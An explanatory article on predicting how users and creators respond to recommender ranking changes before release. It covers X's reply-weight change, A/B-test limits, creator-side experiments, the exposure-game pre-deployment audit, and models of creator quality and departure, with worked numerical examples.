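# Predicting how creators and users will respond to a recommender change before it ships

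## What has to be predicted before a recommender change ships

A recommender system is the software that selects and orders the items a platform shows each user, such as the videos in a TikTok feed, the posts under "For You" on X, or the films on a Netflix home page. The version of the ordering rules in use at a given time is the platform's ranking policy. Engineers replace this policy frequently, sometimes by training a new model and sometimes by editing a single number. When the order changes, both users and creators behave differently. Creators here are anyone who supplies items to the platform and may alter them to get more recommendations.

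Those reactions largely determine whether a change does what its designers wanted, and they are hard to foresee. The MIT social scientist Dean Eckles argued in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking* (2021), that the effects of ranking are difficult to quantify even with a company's private data, partly because people respond to new algorithms in complex and often strategic ways.

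### From past behaviour to a ranked list

A large platform cannot score every item each time somebody opens the app, so it first picks a manageable set of candidates and then ranks them. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) quotes YouTube's engineers, who describe selecting a few hundred candidates from a huge stock of videos and then scoring each candidate.

Some candidates are recent posts by accounts the user follows. Others are found by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that places a user or an item in a space where closeness stands for predicted liking. Suppose each list has only two numbers, the first tracking cooking and the second football. A user at (0.8, 0.6) leans towards cooking. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives a cooking video at (1, 0) a score of 0.8 and a football video at (0, 1) a score of 0.6. Real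 embeddings are much longer and their numbers have no such labels; a model learns them from what people liked, watched and skipped. In the code released by X (2026), one network turns a user's history into an embedding, another turns each post into one, and the system retrieves the posts with the highest scores. Even the small demonstration model in that release uses 256 numbers per embedding.

Some recommenders order the final list by this same product. X, like other established social platforms, adds a step. For each candidate a second model predicts how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, block its author and so on, and the system adds up the predictions, each with its own weight:

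score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + … + w(block) × P(block)

Unwelcome actions such as blocking have negative weights. The system makes a few adjustments, such as lowering the score of the fifth post by the same author, then sorts the candidates and shows the highest-scoring ones.

A creator's exposure is the share of user attention that the recommender gives to their items. The highest-scoring item need not get all of a user's attention, and a setting called temperature (τ) controls how evenly the recommender spreads it. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) uses a formula in which an item's chance of being seen is proportional to exp(score/τ). At a temperature of 1, the cooking and football videos above would get 55% and 45% of this user's attention. At 0.1 the split is 88% to 12%, and at zero the cooking video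 gets all of it.

### A heavier weight on replies

Researchers collected the X feeds of 715 American users in late 2024 and found that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on what the recommender showed next, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). People often replied to posts that offended their values, and the recommender counted those replies as interest and showed them more such posts. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) also describes this mechanism.

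On July 13, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, announced a small boost for posts by "mutuals", people who follow each other. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reproduces his post. According to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), X put its working weights online on August 13. In JOPR's reading of that code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a predicted like is weighted 0.5 and a predicted reply 5, rising to 20 when the item is an original post by a mutual.

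Suppose a user's mutuals have written two posts. One is a recipe, with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply. The other is a complaint about the local buses, with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Counting only those two actions, the recipe ranks higher under the old weights, 0.11 to 0.10. With the same predictions, the complaint ranks higher under the new weights, 0.25 to 0.14.

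Any engineer with the code can calculate in advance how a change will reorder the feed. That calculation doesn't predict how people will respond to the new order, which platforms usually investigate in stages.

### Four stages of release

The easiest evidence to get comes from logs of what users saw and did. Engineers apply the new weights to these logs and estimate how the new ordering would have performed. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini, 2021), a paper from Booking.com, points out that this lets a team compare many policies in parallel without exposing anyone to them. But the estimates have reasonable statistical power only when the new policy is close to the one that produced the logs. If the old policy almost never showed bus complaints at the top of a feed, the logs contain almost no reactions to seeing them there. Platforms reduce this problem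 by adding a little random noise to the scores, Eckles notes, so that the logs include some unusual orderings.

A simulator is a program that generates artificial user or creator responses to a ranking policy. Developers can run it as often as they like and vary things that no live experiment controls, such as people's preferences or market conditions. The results depend on the assumptions they build into it.

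The platform then tests the policy on people with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users or creators to the old or the new policy and compares outcomes. If users with the new reply weight average 1.1 replies a day and users with the old one average 1.0, the treatment effect, meaning the difference caused by the new policy, is 0.1 replies a day. Random assignment justifies attributing that difference to the policy. Bernardi and colleagues call such experiments the gold standard, but note that a company can run only a few at once, each may be expensive, and the result may not carry over to other conditions, a particular worry where the environment keeps changing.

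If the numbers look good, the engineers give everyone the new policy. They can then observe real behaviour at full scale, but they have no clean comparison unless they keep some users on the old policy.

### Four responses, at different speeds

Clicks, likes and replies shift within hours of a recommender change. At that point, users are reacting only to the new order of items, because nothing else has had time to change.

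Habits and tastes take weeks or months to change, and the eventual change can be the opposite of the first reaction. Eckles gives the hypothetical example of a relative who posts about fishing but also posts a lot about politics the reader dislikes. An algorithmic feed hides most of the political posts. A chronological feed shows them all, so the reader gets fed up, unfollows the relative, and may end up seeing fewer opposing views than before. A test that stopped after a week would show an increase instead. Some changes also persist after the policy that caused them ends. In a 2023 experiment with 4,965 active X users in the United States, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed's effects on political views persisted after people returned to a chronological feed, Nature Asia reports.

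Creators have to notice that their reach has changed, guess why, make something different and wait to see how it does. Some may give up instead. Where an algorithm, rather than a list of followers, determines who sees a post, a change that devalues one type of content could wipe out a creator at any time, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Other creators adapt with some skill, as happened with political messaging in Poland after Facebook's 2018 feed change. On X, the obvious way to adapt to a large weight on replies is to fish for them. By December 2026, X's public code contained labels for posts that push people to reply and a rule that such posts earn no points for predicted replies, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Mick could not confirm that the rule was live. The rule suggests that reply fishing was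 a nuisance, but it does not show that the July boost caused it.

Finally, the recommender changes too. Engineers retrain the model on the behaviour that the new policy has produced, and the retrained model makes different predictions, which shape the next round of behaviour. The pace of this feedback loop, which also affected X's angry repliers, depends on how often the company retrains.

The stages differ a good deal in how much of this they bring to light:

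| Stage | Immediate clicks | Habits and tastes | Creators' output | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline metrics | Yes, for policies close to the old one | No | No | No |
| Simulation | As modelled | As modelled | As modelled | As modelled |
| A/B test on a small share of users | Yes | Only if the test runs long enough | Hardly at all | Partly, since both groups often feed the same training data |
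| Full rollout | Yes, without a clean comparison | Yes, slowly | Yes, late | Yes |

The shared training data in the last column creates a separate bias, which *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) addresses. The gap in the creators' column is wider.

### Why creators are the hardest to test

According to Hron and colleagues, A/B tests miss the effect on creators for two reasons. Any change in content comes some time after a release, and a platform cannot easily assign creators to separate groups.

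If X tried its new reply weight on 2% of users, a creator with followers all over the platform would still have 98% of their audience on the old weight and little reason to post differently, so the test would miss the response that a full rollout would provoke. If some creators did adapt, viewers in both groups would see the adapted posts, and the effect would cancel out when the groups were compared. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025), from a platform where creators upload over 4 million videos a day, rejects the ordinary user-split test for this reason.

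If an experiment splits creators instead of users, the platform must still show each viewer a single list. It therefore has to rank some creators' items by the new policy and the rest by the old one, then merge the two rankings. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) treats this as far more complex than a test on users. The two groups of creators also compete for the same viewers, so one group's gain is partly the other's loss, which researchers call interference.

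The thorough remedy is to separate the groups completely, so that treated viewers see only treated creators. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how this separation affects viewing at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. They used the same ranking policy throughout and gave two groups 10% of viewers each, but served one group content from 70% of creators and the other from 10%. The group with fewer creators spent 12.3% less time on new and little-known content and finished 19.0% fewer stories. In a real test, both groups would have the same loss, so most of it would cancel out of the comparison, but the result would still describe a market with less choice than the one after launch. The researchers calculated that limiting the loss of view time to 5% would require 47% of all creators and viewers in each group, which leaves room for only one experiment at a time.

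Creators did react to having a smaller audience. In a companion comparison, creators restricted to 10% of viewers received 32.1% less view time for such content than creators with access to 70% of viewers, and they submitted 2.4% fewer items. With both sides cut to 2%, view time was 46.3% lower and submissions were 3.6% lower. But the rules stayed the same throughout, so these results give little guide to what creators would make if the rules began to reward something new.

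### Audits before release and audits with test accounts

Hron and colleagues propose a pre-deployment audit, which assesses a ranking policy's likely effects before it is released to the public. Instead of waiting to see how creators respond, they propose calculating the response from the policy and an assumption about what creators want. They do this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no creator can gain by changing only their own content.

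In a toy example, a platform has a hundred viewers and two creators, and its policy directs sixty viewers to cooking videos and forty to football. If both creators make cooking videos, they get thirty viewers each, and either could get forty by switching to football. If one makes cooking videos and the other football videos, neither gains by switching, so this is the equilibrium. A new policy then shifts ten viewers from football to cooking. The football creator is left with thirty viewers but could get thirty-five by switching to cooking, and so switches. An A/B test on users would have recorded a modest drop in football viewing, but at the new equilibrium neither creator makes football videos.

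Most outside audits examine a system that is already running, often through test accounts, or "sock puppets", that imitate users and record what the platform shows them. Eckles cites a study in which eight artificial Twitter accounts received fewer external links in the algorithmic timeline than in the chronological one. He objects that such comparisons don't show what would happen if the algorithm changed for many people over a longer period, because test accounts don't react as real users might, by getting annoyed, unfollowing people or posting differently. Timing is also a legal matter, because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess some risks before they deploy a feature.

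### Direction, size and unfamiliar policies

Three questions apply to every method, from equations to live experiments: does it get the direction of the response right, does it get the size right, and does it hold for a policy unlike any the platform has tried? A method can do well on one of these and fail on another.

The direction of an effect is the easiest thing to predict, but a short test can miss even that, as the example of the relative with the fishing photographs shows. The size of the effect is harder to predict. In a post on X reported by 404 Media, Bier said a "15x boost" for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but by JOPR's reading, the code adds 15 points to a weight of 5, a fourfold increase. Even a known change in score doesn't determine the change in reach. When Twitter's code showed a boost of two to four times for paying subscribers, the Knight First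 Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* cautioned that the gain in reach could fall below or above that range, depending on the user and the tweet.

Responses to unfamiliar policies are the hardest to predict, because every method relies on something already observed. Shen and colleagues fitted a formula to their comparison of 70% with 10% of creators and then applied it to the smaller group, with 2% of creators and 2% of viewers. It predicted a 21.3% loss of view time, but the actual loss was 29.8%. Live experiments have the same limit. In 2012 Facebook gave over a million Americans a feed that favoured hard news, and a preliminary analysis found that it raised political knowledge and turnout. Eckles points out that the new ranking differed only moderately from the usual one, so the result is less informative about a switch to a chronological feed.

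## The exposure game: an audit based on what the algorithm rewards

A platform has no record of how creators respond to a policy it has never tried, but it can work out which content that policy would reward. Hron and colleagues used this idea to build a pre-deployment audit, which they presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. In their model, which they call an exposure game, creators compete for a fixed pool of attention by choosing what to make. The auditor looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no creator can gain exposure by changing only their own content. Hron and colleagues interpret the content at that equilibrium as what the algorithm implicitly incentivises.

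### The rules

The recommender in the game is already trained, and its embedding c for each user is fixed. Each of n creators chooses an embedding s for their content. The only restriction is that s must have length 1, meaning that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. The permitted embeddings form a unit sphere, which is a circle in two dimensions and the surface of a ball in three.

A user's score for an item is c·s, the sum of products from the earlier example of cooking and football videos. Creator i's exposure is then

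exposure of creator i = average over users of exp(c·sᵢ/τ) ÷ [exp(c·s₁/τ) + … + exp(c·sₙ/τ)]

The fraction is a softmax, the temperature rule described earlier. At τ = 0, creators who tie for the top score split the user's attention equally. Each creator tries to maximise their own exposure. The exposures always add up to 1, so one creator can gain exposure only if others lose it.

Some real systems work much like this. Hron and colleagues take the softmax rule partly from *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018), which applied it at YouTube. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the YouTube policy chose among about a million videos using a softmax with a temperature, although it did not run the whole recommender. Other companies use τ only in training. *From Sessions to Serving* (2026) describes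 a production system that does this and then retrieves the highest-scoring items, which for a creator is closer to τ = 0. An auditor therefore has to find out how the system serves items, because the τ in its training code may not affect exposure.

The unit sphere needs more justification. It stops a creator from doubling every positive score by doubling every number in s, so creators can change what kind of content they make but cannot make it more appealing to everyone at once. Allegro, an online marketplace, does scale its product embeddings to length 1 (*Suggest, Complement, Inspire*, 2025). If a platform instead ranks by the dot product of unscaled embeddings, their length affects the ranking. Atamaniuk (2026), in *Orthogonal Norm Growth in Two-Tower Retrieval*, ranked items with and without length within the same trained models. Counting length raised the share of top-100 places that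 went to the most popular 1% of items by 1.6 percentage points on film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation site, and by 20.1 points on Amazon book ratings. On platforms that count length, established items have an advantage that the exposure game leaves out.

User embeddings can have any length. Doubling both the embeddings and τ leaves the game unchanged, so τ = 0.1 can mean a lot of exploration (attention spread beyond the top item) on one platform and hardly any on another.

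### When creators settle and when they keep moving

A creator plays a pure strategy by committing to one point on the sphere, and a mixed strategy by choosing among several points with fixed probabilities. Hron and colleagues compare a mixed strategy to making several items and dividing time or money among them. They prove that every exposure game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. For τ above zero, this follows from a standard theorem of game theory because a small change in content causes only a small change in exposure. The result also holds at τ = 0, where exposure can jump when a tie breaks.

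A pure equilibrium may not exist. Suppose three equally large groups of users sit at even intervals around a circle, and two creators compete at τ = 0. Wherever one creator stands, the other can find a point that scores higher with two of the three groups, taking two thirds of the audience. For any pair of positions, at least one creator has half the audience or less and can do better by moving.

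This example needs users in opposing directions, which requires negative numbers in the embeddings, and some recommenders don't allow negative numbers. In a non-negative model with two numbers per embedding, all users lie on a quarter of the circle, and two creators at τ = 0 can both settle at the median user. Hron and colleagues stress that the choice between non-negative and unconstrained embeddings, which engineers may regard as a technical detail, significantly affects whether equilibria exist and what they look like.

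High temperatures make the outcome much simpler. When τ is large, exp(x/τ) is very close to 1 + x/τ, and the exposure formula reduces to roughly

exposure of creator i ≈ 1/n + (1/nτ) × (c̄·sᵢ − average of c̄·s over all creators)

where c̄ is the average of all the user embeddings. Individual users have dropped out of the formula, and all that matters is how well an item suits the average user. The best a creator can do is to point s in the direction of c̄. Since every creator faces the same problem, they all make the same thing.

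The exception is when user embeddings average to zero. For example, if half the users are at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0), creators have no common target. Non-negative embeddings cannot cancel out this way.

Hron and colleagues explain why exploration can reduce diversity, although people often expect it to increase diversity by giving niche items exposure they would not otherwise get. At a high τ, the recommender sends a niche creator many users who don't care for the niche and sends many of the niche's fans elsewhere, so the creator gets little reward for serving those fans well. At a low τ, the creator can reach nearly all of them and has good reason to find a niche and defend it.

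### A worked example

Suppose 60% of users are cooking fans at (1, 0), 40% are football fans at (0, 1), and there are two creators. The average user is at (0.6, 0.4). Scaled to length 1, that becomes (0.83, 0.55), which represents a cooking video with a good deal of football in it.

At τ = 1, both creators settle there and each gets half the exposure. A creator who switches to pure cooking at (1, 0) gets 54.2% of the cooking fans' attention but only 36.5% of the football fans', or 47.1% overall. Any other move also leaves the creator who makes it with less than half.

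At τ = 0.1, the same switch increases the creator's share of attention. The pure cooking creator gets 84.3% of the cooking fans' attention and 0.4% of the football fans', or 50.7% overall. This small gain is enough to make (0.83, 0.55) unstable. The rival does best by making cooking videos with a little football in them, at about (0.97, 0.23), which get 62% of the total. The first creator then does best at about (0.92, 0.39), with 56%. The two keep moving towards (0.83, 0.55) in turn until one of them can get more attention by switching back to pure cooking, and the cycle repeats.

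At τ = 0.1, the two creators would keep moving because no pair of points is stable. The creators are interchangeable and their shares add up to 1, so if any pair were stable, there would also be a stable point where both could stand together. The only candidate is the average direction, which is not stable at τ = 0.1. The two creators stay together when τ is above about 0.106 and have no pure equilibrium when it is below that.

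Hron and colleagues also consider approximate equilibria, in which no creator can gain more than a small amount ε by switching. If ε is one percentage point, the meeting point (0.83, 0.55) passes at τ = 0.1, where the most a creator can gain is about 0.7 points. It fails even this looser standard at τ = 0.01, where switching to pure cooking gains a creator ten points.

At exactly τ = 0, two creators can settle again, this time with both making only cooking videos. Each gets half of all users, including half the football fans, who see cooking videos because there is nothing else. A creator who switched to football would get only 40%. With three creators, staying at cooking brings each a third of the users, so one switches to football to get the 40%. The other two split the cooking fans, which gives them 30% of all users each.

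However, an auditor can't use τ = 0 to approximate a very small τ. At τ = 0, a cooking creator who adds a little football loses every cooking fan to the rival. At τ = 0.01, a creator who moves from (1, 0) to about (0.999, 0.05) keeps nearly half of the cooking fans and takes almost all the football fans, for 68% of the total.

The number of creators matters as much as the temperature:

| τ | Two creators | Ten creators |
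|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both at (0.83, 0.55) | All at (0.83, 0.55) |
| 0.1 | No pure equilibrium | Six almost exactly at cooking, four at football |
| 0 | Both at cooking | Six at cooking, four at football |

With ten creators and τ = 0.1, a football specialist gets a tenth of the total exposure, the same as every other creator, and has no reason to move away from football. The creators divide among topics in proportion to the audience for each.

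Suppose these ten creators have settled at τ = 0.1, and the platform raises τ to 1 to give users more variety. Before any creator reacts, cooking fans see cooking 80% of the time, and football fans see football 64% of the time. A matching item scores 1 and the other kind scores 0, so the average scores are 0.80 and 0.64. An A/B test on users would measure these scores. Once all ten creators have moved to (0.83, 0.55), no video is about football alone, and the average scores are 0.83 for cooking fans and 0.55 for football fans. The majority does slightly better than in the test, and the minority does considerably worse.

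### How to run the audit

Real embeddings have too many dimensions to find the equilibrium by hand, so Hron and colleagues search for it numerically in five steps.

1. Train the recommender on past ratings or plays, exactly as the platform would before a release.

2. Freeze the user embeddings. They represent the demand that creators will compete for.

3. Place some artificial creators on the unit sphere and improve each one's position by gradient ascent, a method that repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which exposure rises fastest. After each step, rescale the creator's embedding to length 1.

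4. When the creators stop moving, test the end point. At an equilibrium no creator can gain by a small move in any direction, so the slope of each creator's exposure should be zero, and the exposure should fall away on all sides.

5. Examine the resulting content. The auditor can count how many distinct clusters the creators have formed and check which groups of users the content suits.

In the gradient from step 3, each user pulls creator i's item towards their own embedding with a force proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the user sees the item. The pull is strongest when p is one half and almost vanishes when p is near 0 or 1, which is why temperature has so much influence. At a high τ, p is close to 1/n for every user, so all users pull about equally and the item moves towards their average. At a low τ, p is near 0 or 1 for most users, so the item moves mainly towards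 the few users in between. The search may then get stuck if a creator starts with hardly any audience, because the total pull on their item is very weak.

The audit requires little computation. With 13,698 users, 100 creators and 50 numbers per embedding, scoring every item for every user takes about 68 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. A large platform would have far more users and creators, but it could run the audit on a sample.

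Platforms can apply the method to any recommender that scores items by the product of two embeddings, whether the embeddings come from a simple factorisation or a deep network. X's retrieval stage scores items this way, but its final ranking uses a weighted sum of predicted actions. The reply boost of July 2026 changed one of those weights, and the exposure game as Hron and colleagues define it has no such weights. To audit that change, an auditor would first have to approximate the ranking formula with embeddings or extend the game.

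### What the audit found on films and music

Hron and colleagues tried the audit on two public datasets. MovieLens-100K contains 100,000 film ratings by 943 users, and their LastFM data record what 13,698 users listened to. They trained two kinds of factorisation model, one unconstrained and one non-negative, with either 3 or 50 numbers per embedding. They then ran the game with 10 or 100 creators at temperatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, using five random seeds and ten runs for each. The repeated runs matter because gradient ascent can reach different solutions from different starting points.

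On both datasets, creators clustered more as τ rose, until they all made the same thing, which agrees with the theory for high temperatures. The experiment also shows how high τ has to be before the clustering sets in, which a platform would need to know. The theory alone doesn't settle this because it depends on the embeddings. Two models with similar accuracy on past ratings could have different thresholds.

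In the MovieLens data, 71% of users are men. Hron and colleagues found that creators had an incentive to aim content at men, which they cautiously attribute to this majority. They also report that the bias towards users and creators of a particular gender depended strongly on how expressive the model was, meaning roughly how much detail its embeddings could capture. A team that enlarges its embeddings to improve accuracy may therefore change which groups creators have reason to serve, without having considered that effect.

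A simplified case shows how a majority can have this effect. If men and women had entirely separate tastes, with men at (1, 0) and women at (0, 1), then at a high τ every creator would settle in the direction of (0.71, 0.29), where items score 0.93 with men and 0.38 with women. The two scores are in the same ratio as the sizes of the groups. Real tastes overlap, so the actual gap would be smaller, but a minority can be served worse even if the recommender estimates everyone's preferences perfectly.

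The link between temperature and uniformity also holds in a related game. In *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024) assume that creators want engagement, so a creator gains more from showing an item to someone who likes it than to someone who doesn't. They also replace the sphere with a fixed budget that each creator divides among the dimensions of the embedding. With non-negative embeddings and some conditions on the users and the number of creators, they prove that in equilibrium each creator puts the whole budget into a single dimension instead of a blend like (0.83, 0.55).

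In their experiments with 100 creators on MovieLens-100K, all the creators chose the same dimension at τ = 100. They began to specialise at a τ of around 10, and specialised most at 0.01, the lowest setting tried. Two quite different sets of assumptions therefore lead to the same direction of effect, though they differ on where the change happens and what the uniform content looks like. Acharya and colleagues regard specialised creators as the norm on real platforms, and think their game matches this better.

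They also tested what happens when the recommender first selects the best few items for a user and spreads attention only among those, as a platform with a candidate stage might. They looked for equilibria by letting creators take turns making their best reply. When every item was eligible, the search succeeded in all 360 trials at temperatures (τ) of 0.1 and above. When only the top ten were eligible, it succeeded in 147 trials at τ = 0.1 and 165 at τ = 1. A failed search doesn't prove no equilibrium exists. But if creators on a real platform also improve their content by responding to what others are doing now, they may not settle either, and an audit that describes one final state would then mislead.

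### How far to trust the prediction

Hron and colleagues acknowledge most of their model's weaknesses. They assume that creators are rational, know exactly how the recommender works and what users want, and can place an item anywhere on the sphere. A real video-maker knows only some of last month's viewing figures. They can change a video's topic, length or title, but nobody outside the company can tell how those changes will move its embedding. Some points on the sphere may not correspond to any video that anyone could make.

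This objection has more force at high temperatures, where the differences in reward are small. With ten creators at τ = 1 in the cooking and football example, a creator who sticks to pure cooking gets 9.4% of the exposure instead of 10%. Ordinary week-to-week variation could easily hide that loss of about one view in sixteen. At τ = 100, the loss would be too small to detect. The game still predicts that everyone converges, because its creators respond to any gain, however small. At τ = 0.1, a creator who misjudges the audience can lose almost all of their exposure, and would surely notice. The audit's best-known prediction, that heavy exploration makes content uniform, therefore depends on the weakest incentives in the model.

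Acharya and colleagues, who make the same assumptions, defend rationality on the ground that many creators have a strong profit motive. They concede that full control is less realistic and describe the model as a first-order approximation. Hron and colleagues make a similar case for treating exposure as the goal, because creators usually need to be seen whether they want money or political influence. This defence is reasonable if the audit is meant to describe incentives, since a reward for divisive content is worth knowing about even if creators take a year to discover it. It is not enough for a forecast of next quarter's content, because the game doesn't model time or how fast creators learn.

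The fixed pool of attention causes a different kind of error. In the game with two creators at τ = 0, football fans watch cooking videos forever, although their score for them is zero, and the platform loses nothing. Real users would watch less or leave, creators would lose their views, and the platform might well reverse the change. Hron and colleagues acknowledge that the game leaves out platforms' constant efforts to increase their user numbers and daily use. The omission is most serious for policies that serve a minority badly, which are among those an audit should catch.

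All creators in the game are equally skilled, too. A cooking channel can make football videos as good as anyone's, so it switches as soon as football gets slightly more exposure. In practice, skills and reputations keep many creators where they are. The game also has no rules for varying what a user sees, such as X's lower score for the fifth post by the same author. Other researchers have added production costs and the option to quit, which affect the predictions.

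The frozen embeddings represent only the recommender's estimate of what users like, so creators who chase exposure chase that estimate. Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, keep the unit sphere and non-negative embeddings but separate users' true preferences from the estimated ones. In their model, the platform chooses how strongly to regularise, meaning how far to pull its estimates towards zero to avoid fitting random noise in the data. Strong regularisation gives stable estimates that miss some of each user's particular tastes.

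A distorted estimate of users' preferences puts existing items in the wrong order and, when creators adapt, also affects what they make. In every configuration they tested on MovieLens-100K and Amazon reviews, Wang and colleagues found that the best level of regularisation was lower when creators adapted than when content was fixed. A team that tunes its model on past data alone would therefore tend to regularise too much. In the exposure audit, content that looks well suited to users in step 5 may suit only the model's estimate of their preferences. An auditor could check this by asking users to rate some existing items close to the equilibrium points.

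The numerical test in step 4 checks only small moves, so it can miss a profitable long jump. In the worked example with τ = 0.1, two creators at (0.83, 0.55) pass the test because any small move by either of them loses exposure. But either could gain exposure by jumping to (1, 0), past worse positions in between. The audit would report a stable state with both creators making the same video, although the game has no pure equilibrium.

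The local test becomes more reliable with more creators in this example. With three or more, it correctly rejects the meeting point at τ = 0.1, and with ten it does so at any τ below about 0.51. An auditor can also test long jumps directly by moving each creator in turn to many other points and recalculating their exposure. This works well in two or three dimensions. In fifty dimensions, even a very large number of random points would cover little of the sphere, so it makes more sense to try promising points, such as the embeddings of popular items or the centres of groups of similar users.

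Hron and colleagues did not compare their equilibria with the behaviour of real creators, and could hardly have done so with the datasets they used. MovieLens-100K holds ratings from the late 1990s, and the studios that made those films were not competing for a place in MovieLens recommendations. The experiments show that the audit can run on real user data and that its results vary with the design of the recommender. They do not show whether a platform's creators would converge if it raised τ. Some of the evidence on that question comes from separate experiments with human authors.

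When asked for more realistic models, Hron and colleagues agreed that these are an important direction for research, but argued that lack of access to data is a critical obstacle to testing any of them. Almost all platforms are privately owned, and academics can't see the embeddings, the changes to the ranking policy and creators' later output together. A platform could test a model on its own records by taking the user embeddings from just before a past change, computing the equilibria under the old and new policies, and checking whether creators' items moved in the predicted direction over the following months.

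Wider access would also carry a risk, because creators could use the same optimiser to game a platform, as Hron and colleagues warn. A creator who has the user embeddings can hold everyone else's content fixed and calculate what content would get the most exposure. This removes much of the guesswork that makes full information an unrealistic assumption today. A platform could avoid giving the embeddings to the people with the most to gain from them by letting approved auditors run the calculation on its own servers and releasing only the results.

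## How the prediction changes with the model of the creator

Creators in the exposure game can change topic freely, but they cannot improve their work, post more often, use clickbait or quit. Other models allow each of these actions. An auditor can get a different prediction for the same users and ranking policy by changing the model's assumptions about what creators want and what they can do.

### Quality that costs money

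In Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, creators choose how good an item is as well as what it is about. An item is an embedding p of any length. Its direction is the genre and its length, written ‖p‖, is the quality. The recommender shows each user the one item with the highest score, and a creator earns

profit = number of users won − ‖p‖^k

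where k, which is at least 1, sets how steeply costs rise with quality.

The value of k determines whether creators specialise. Suppose two equally large groups of users have embeddings separated by an angle θ. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which every creator makes the same genre exists only if k is at most 2/(1 − cos θ), regardless of the number of creators. For cooking fans at (1, 0) and football fans at (0, 1), the angle is 90 degrees and the threshold is 2. If their tastes overlap enough to narrow the angle to 60 degrees, the threshold rises to 4.

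The reason is that a video that pleases both groups costs more to make as k rises. A video that scores 1 with cooking fans alone costs 1, so two specialist videos cost 2. A video that scores 1 with both groups must be at (1, 1), which has length √2, so it costs 2^(k/2). When k is 1, that is 1.41, less than the cost of two specialist videos. The costs are equal when k is 2, and when k is 4 the video for both groups costs twice as much as the two specialist videos.

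This model and the exposure game can both predict uniform content, but the content they predict differs. In this model, the single genre, where it exists, is the direction that maximises the product of all users' scores. With 60% cooking fans and 40% football fans, that direction is (0.77, 0.63), which contains more football than the exposure game's (0.83, 0.55). An audit based on production costs would therefore report a smaller disadvantage for the minority.

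How a platform divides rewards among creators also affects quality. In *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025) leave out genre and give each creator a reward that depends on rank, minus the cost of quality. If each improvement costs at least as much as the last, the platform gets the highest average quality by paying everyone equally except the last-place creator, who gets nothing. To get the best single item, it should usually give the whole reward to the top-ranked creator. With three creators, a total reward of 1 and a cost equal to the square of quality, switching from the equal split to winner-takes-all lowers average quality from 0.56 to 0.50 but raises the average quality of the best item from 0.67 to 0.75. An auditor who reports that a change "raises quality" therefore has to specify whether that means average quality or the quality of the best item.

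Zhu and colleagues also find that a newcomer with the same costs as everyone else cannot expect to profit from joining such a market if perfect quality costs more than the whole reward, the platform keeps rewarding the same top places, and the incumbents carry on as before. This barrier protects quality, because the reward pool is fixed and unlimited entry would shrink each creator's share towards nothing, and average quality with it. A platform can also create a barrier on purpose by charging an entry fee and adding the money to the rewards, and they show that this can improve quality.

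### Creators who leave

In *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020), creators decide only whether to stay or leave. A creator whose exposure in a period reaches a threshold stays and keeps making the same kind of content, while one whose exposure falls short leaves for good.

Their small example has six users and three creators, each of whom needs two users per period to stay. Matching every user to the nearest creator gives the creators three, two and one users. In one version of the example, the users' total satisfaction is 10.2 in the first period. The third creator then leaves, their only user gets nothing from the remaining creators, and the total falls to 8.2 permanently. The platform could instead give every creator two users by moving two users to their second choice, which they like almost as much as their first. Total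 satisfaction is then 9.8 in every period, so a one-period test would favor the first policy even though the second is better over two or more periods.

In larger simulations, Mladenov and colleagues compared the obvious policy with one that accounts for creators leaving. When some topics were much more popular than others, an average of 34 creators remained under the obvious policy and 42 under the other. Users were also better off under the second policy, which was designed to satisfy users and retained creators only as a means to that end.

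*Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems* (Ben-Porat and Torkan, 2023) shows that keeping a creator sometimes satisfies fewer users than letting the creator leave. In a version of its examples recast with cooking and football, a platform has 100 users a month, a cooking creator who needs 10 views to stay and a football creator who needs 60. If half the users are football fans, the football creator gets only 50 views and leaves, and those fans have nothing they like. Showing football to ten cooking fans each month keeps the football creator and satisfies 90% of users. But if only ten users are football fans, the platform would have to show football to 50 cooking fans, so it does better to let the football creator leave.

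A creator can also leave because of bad luck. If both creators need 40 views a month to stay and each user is equally likely to be a fan of either, there is about a 3.5% chance each month that one of them falls short. Over 200 months, a departure is almost certain. To predict departures, an auditor needs to know the creators' thresholds, and no platform has a list of them. Ben-Porat and Torkan find that a platform that doesn't know the thresholds can suffer losses that keep growing in proportion to time, whatever learning algorithm it uses.

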